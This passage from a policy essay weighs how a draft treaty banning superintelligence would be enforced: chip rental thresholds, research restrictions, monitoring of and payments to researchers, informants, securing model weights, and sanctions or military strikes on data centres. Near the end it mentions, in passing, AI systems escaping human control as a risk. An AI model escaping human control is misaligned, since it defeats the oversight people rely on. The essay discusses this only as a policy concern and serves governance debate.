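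The threshold for a licence is about 757 H100s (12 million units of a measure on which one H100 counts for 15,840), whereas the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips is 16. By the formula used earlier, 757 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just over two weeks, but would need more than four years to reach 10^26. The licence rule therefore obstructs frontier training but leaves plenty of room for smaller projects.

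The rule also depends on knowing where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, and a front company could hide its real owner. A small state not on the list can rent as many chips as it can pay for. A terrorist group that wanted two dozen H100s to run a downloaded model would be far below the threshold.

If the United States and China agreed on a ban, they could use the same measures against states that did not join. Scher and colleagues would let those states rent monitored chips inside member countries, and also mention cutting off their access altogether. Supervised renting may be safer, because a state that can rent chips has less reason to smuggle them, and inspectors can see how it uses them.

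The US government's legal authority over rented chips is in some doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it power over such services. BIS now maintains that rules from 2023 already prohibited these rentals to Chinese companies (National Law Review), but a court might disagree.

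Many of the companies burdened by these measures have no connection with a forbidden project. Data centres must investigate their customers' owners, and some chip designers face disruption because of where they are based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of Israeli designers, who cannot qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approved status. Malaysia plans a simpler check, requiring data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures could help detect the trick that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, using dummy servers to fool auditors, because a dummy server does not draw as much power as a real one.

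### Restricting research

Hidden chips become more useful as training methods improve, so the draft treaty restricts research as well as hardware. Article VIII covers four subjects:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- training across many sites in ways that could escape monitoring
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- more powerful or efficient AI chip designs

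Officials would classify each restricted project as either "banned" or "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as the steady fall in training costs. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of progress. Another such advance could make an existing threshold useless with little warning. A different kind of AI might need hardly any specialised chips.

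If the restrictions worked, they could delay outsiders for longer than any other measure. If they reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of four. This would slow people with hidden chips as well as those whose chips inspectors had found. But the restrictions would not erase already published research or stop a laboratory in a non-party state from publishing new results.

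American nuclear law is the closest precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. A 1951 law lets agencies order inventors not to publish or even use their own inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of these orders for patents related to cryptography.

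Machine learning would be much harder to keep secret than bomb design, because universities teach it and thousands of companies use it. Research on specialized models is also hard to separate from research on general ones. A method that lets a medical model learn from fewer examples might do the same for a general model, and officials would often have to judge whether it would before anyone had tried it. Under such restrictions, researchers would lose freedom, and patients and businesses would lose some useful discoveries. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

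They also accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. Even if they are right, a research police could still do harm. Citizens of a country with weak courts might live for decades under officials who could interrogate scientists and suppress papers in the name of safety.

Enforcement would probably work best against public research. If journals, conferences and funding bodies stopped supporting a subject, most scientists would move to another, and those who continued in secret would find it harder to build on each other's work. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services would notice a large secret programme, but admit that they might miss a few people exploring a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. Such a group could not, however, test its ideas on thousands of chips.

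### Watching, punishing and paying researchers

Article IX would require each member to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes those who do forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview former frontier researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also monitor where those researchers worked and place auditors inside companies whose business was hard to tell apart from banned research. These measures seem manageable for the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies, but much less so for the 70,000 people who attend the main conferences.

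The table gives a rough judgement of whom each measure could reach.

| Measure | Researcher in a member state | Researcher who has moved to a non-party state | Citizen of a non-party state who never left it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and employment checks | Yes | They may reveal that she has gone | No |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | Only if she travels or has property at home | Only if she travels |
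| Paid civilian work | Yes | Yes, if she can return without going to prison | Yes, with a visa or a foreign grant |
| Protection and rewards for informants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monitoring researchers would therefore serve mainly as a warning. If twenty specialists in large training runs disappeared from their jobs, intelligence services would know to look for a data centre, but monitoring could not bring the specialists back. It would also burden thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, since they would have to account for their careers to two governments. Some might move abroad before the law took effect, which would help the states that the ban was meant to hold back.

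Harsh penalties have a similar drawback. They deter researchers from leaving, but those who have already left have little reason to return if they face prison at home. An amnesty for researchers who came back within a year and described the project they had joined would give governments both the researchers and the information.

Paying researchers to do civilian work is less intrusive. If half of the 5,000 lost their jobs and each received $500,000 a year, the annual cost would be $1.25 billion, slightly less than North Korea allegedly stole from a single cryptocurrency exchange. Taxpayers might resent giving so much to people who were already rich. The grants to Soviet scientists suggest that the payments would reduce, but not eliminate, the number of researchers willing to work for a hostile state.

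Job offers can also draw scientists out of non-party states. A 1992 US law provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise. A small state might have only a few dozen people who could run a large training project, so a similar offer could cripple the project without hacking or bombing it. The state could respond by confiscating its scientists' passports, but that would make jobs there less attractive to foreigners.

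Informants are the best source of information about a project that has already started. The draft treaty would void any contract that forbade them to report a violation. It would also protect their relatives and offer their families asylum. Scher and colleagues make cash rewards optional because some governments might see them as payment for betraying one's country.

The chance that someone informs depends strongly on the size of the project. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is

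1 − (1 − p)^n

If each specialist independently had a 2 per cent chance of informing (an invented figure), the chance of at least one informant would be 64 per cent in a team of 50 and 10 per cent in a team of five. Replacing 45 of the 50 specialists with AI agents would therefore remove most of the potential informants. The remaining five and their families would be in great danger if any of them spoke up, because their government could easily guess who had done it.

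### Securing models and limiting their release

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors. They would track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into models to stop them from helping attackers. Helen Toner summarises and criticises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

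Securing weights would matter more than tracking chips for stopping terrorist groups, because they cannot train a powerful model themselves. If developers stopped releasing weights and nobody stole any, outsiders would have to wait until training became cheap enough for them. Limiting releases could therefore lengthen the delay before outsiders get a model from about six months to several years, though distillation would shorten it again.

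Ending the public release of model weights would not affect models that people had already downloaded. It would also hurt many legitimate users, such as university researchers, small companies and governments that don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. Developers would have to pay for strong security against theft for as long as the ban lasted, since a thief needs to succeed only once.

The recent American rule that restricts rented chips also removes a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight. This changes little in practice, because the requirement was part of an earlier rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced. But the United States now has detailed controls on renting the chips used to train a model and no export control written specifically for the model's weights.

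### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If a state got past all these obstacles, Article XII of the draft treaty would expect coalition members to begin with measures such as trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could hack the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. They would have to keep the action proportionate, announce its purpose, and stop once the threat had ended. They could not use it as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

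Any member could decide on its own that an attack was justified, and the Executive Council would review the decision only afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate for an action that meets the conditions, but that promise does not bind an attacked state that never signed.

Sanctions would work best before a training run began, because a run near the frontier could be over in weeks or months, and trade restrictions rarely change a government's mind that quickly. They could stop a government from importing chips and spare parts, or persuade it in advance that the project would cost too much. But even years of pressure may not be enough, as North Korea's nuclear programme shows.

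Sabotage acts quickly but may only delay a project. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran's programme survived, and in June 2025 both countries bombed its nuclear sites. An attack on a data centre would have to come before training ended, because the owner could copy the finished model's weights to another building in a few hours.

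It would also be hard to know when an attack was justified. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors currently need physical access to a data centre to be sure what its chips are doing. A non-party state would probably refuse to let inspectors in, so its enemies would have to rely on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and informants. With only that evidence, they might bomb a data centre that was only running a hospital service.

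The draft makes such a mistake easier by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Training Falcon 180B, an Emirati model from 2023, took nearly four times the permitted compute, and people can now download much stronger models for free. A state that repeated that training run would meet the draft's definition of a threat. The requirement of proportionality ought to protect it, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

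Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. The target might therefore treat an air strike as the start of a war and call on its allies. If it had nuclear weapons, or a protector that did, the coalition might have to choose between nuclear war and letting the training continue. A strike would also endanger people nearby, since companies often build data centres close to cities.

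A credible threat might make force unnecessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply a similar idea, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", to the great powers: each would be restrained by the expectation that rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. Such threats would not stop a terrorist group running a downloaded model on a few computers. The police would have to find the group through ordinary investigation.

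### Keeping capabilities out or preparing for them

Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks governments cannot keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists for long. The first model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might need a world-class computing cluster, but within a couple of years a gaming chip might be enough. Controls would therefore have to cover more and more people, and they would become less effective. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

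According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts have worked as well as they have partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equally lasting bottleneck.

Toner would use the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences. Her examples include helping power and water companies to improve their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as illustrations, since she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had earlier urged governments, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), to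 reduce the harm caused by a given level of AI's spread as well as limiting the spread.

She supports modest delays, such as keeping new models private for months or years, because they lengthen the buffer. She admits her approach could fail if AI advanced very quickly or defences took too long to build.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. Even where defence is eventually possible, as it may be with software, attackers could strike before every hospital and power station had fixed its systems. They also expect superintelligence to lead to new weapons that nobody can prepare for, and think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one of these would be catastrophic.

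The argument against relying on defences is persuasive for superintelligence, since nobody can design a defence against an unknown weapon. It is less persuasive for the models that terrorist groups can already download, because no treaty can take those models back. Defences against them may be imperfect, but they would help whichever model an attacker had and however the attacker got it.

Toner limits her case to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. She thinks chip controls are a realistic way to limit how many actors can build the largest clusters, and sees some promise in using features built into chips to verify an agreement between the United States and China. She also suspects that some people who talk about terrorists are more worried about losing control of AI, and that this leads them to appear to support more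 surveillance than they need.

Her argument about falling costs is still a problem for a long ban on superintelligence. Restrictions on research could slow the fall in costs, but they are the hardest part of the draft treaty to reconcile with free inquiry. Without them, a ban might hold for several years and then become steadily harder to enforce.

Those years would be valuable for building defences against capabilities the leaders had already tested. Many hospitals, software companies and health agencies could not afford to build these defences without public money. But better software security would also stop ordinary criminals, and disease monitoring would help in a natural pandemic. Much of the spending would therefore be worthwhile even if no terrorist group ever used AI for a large attack.
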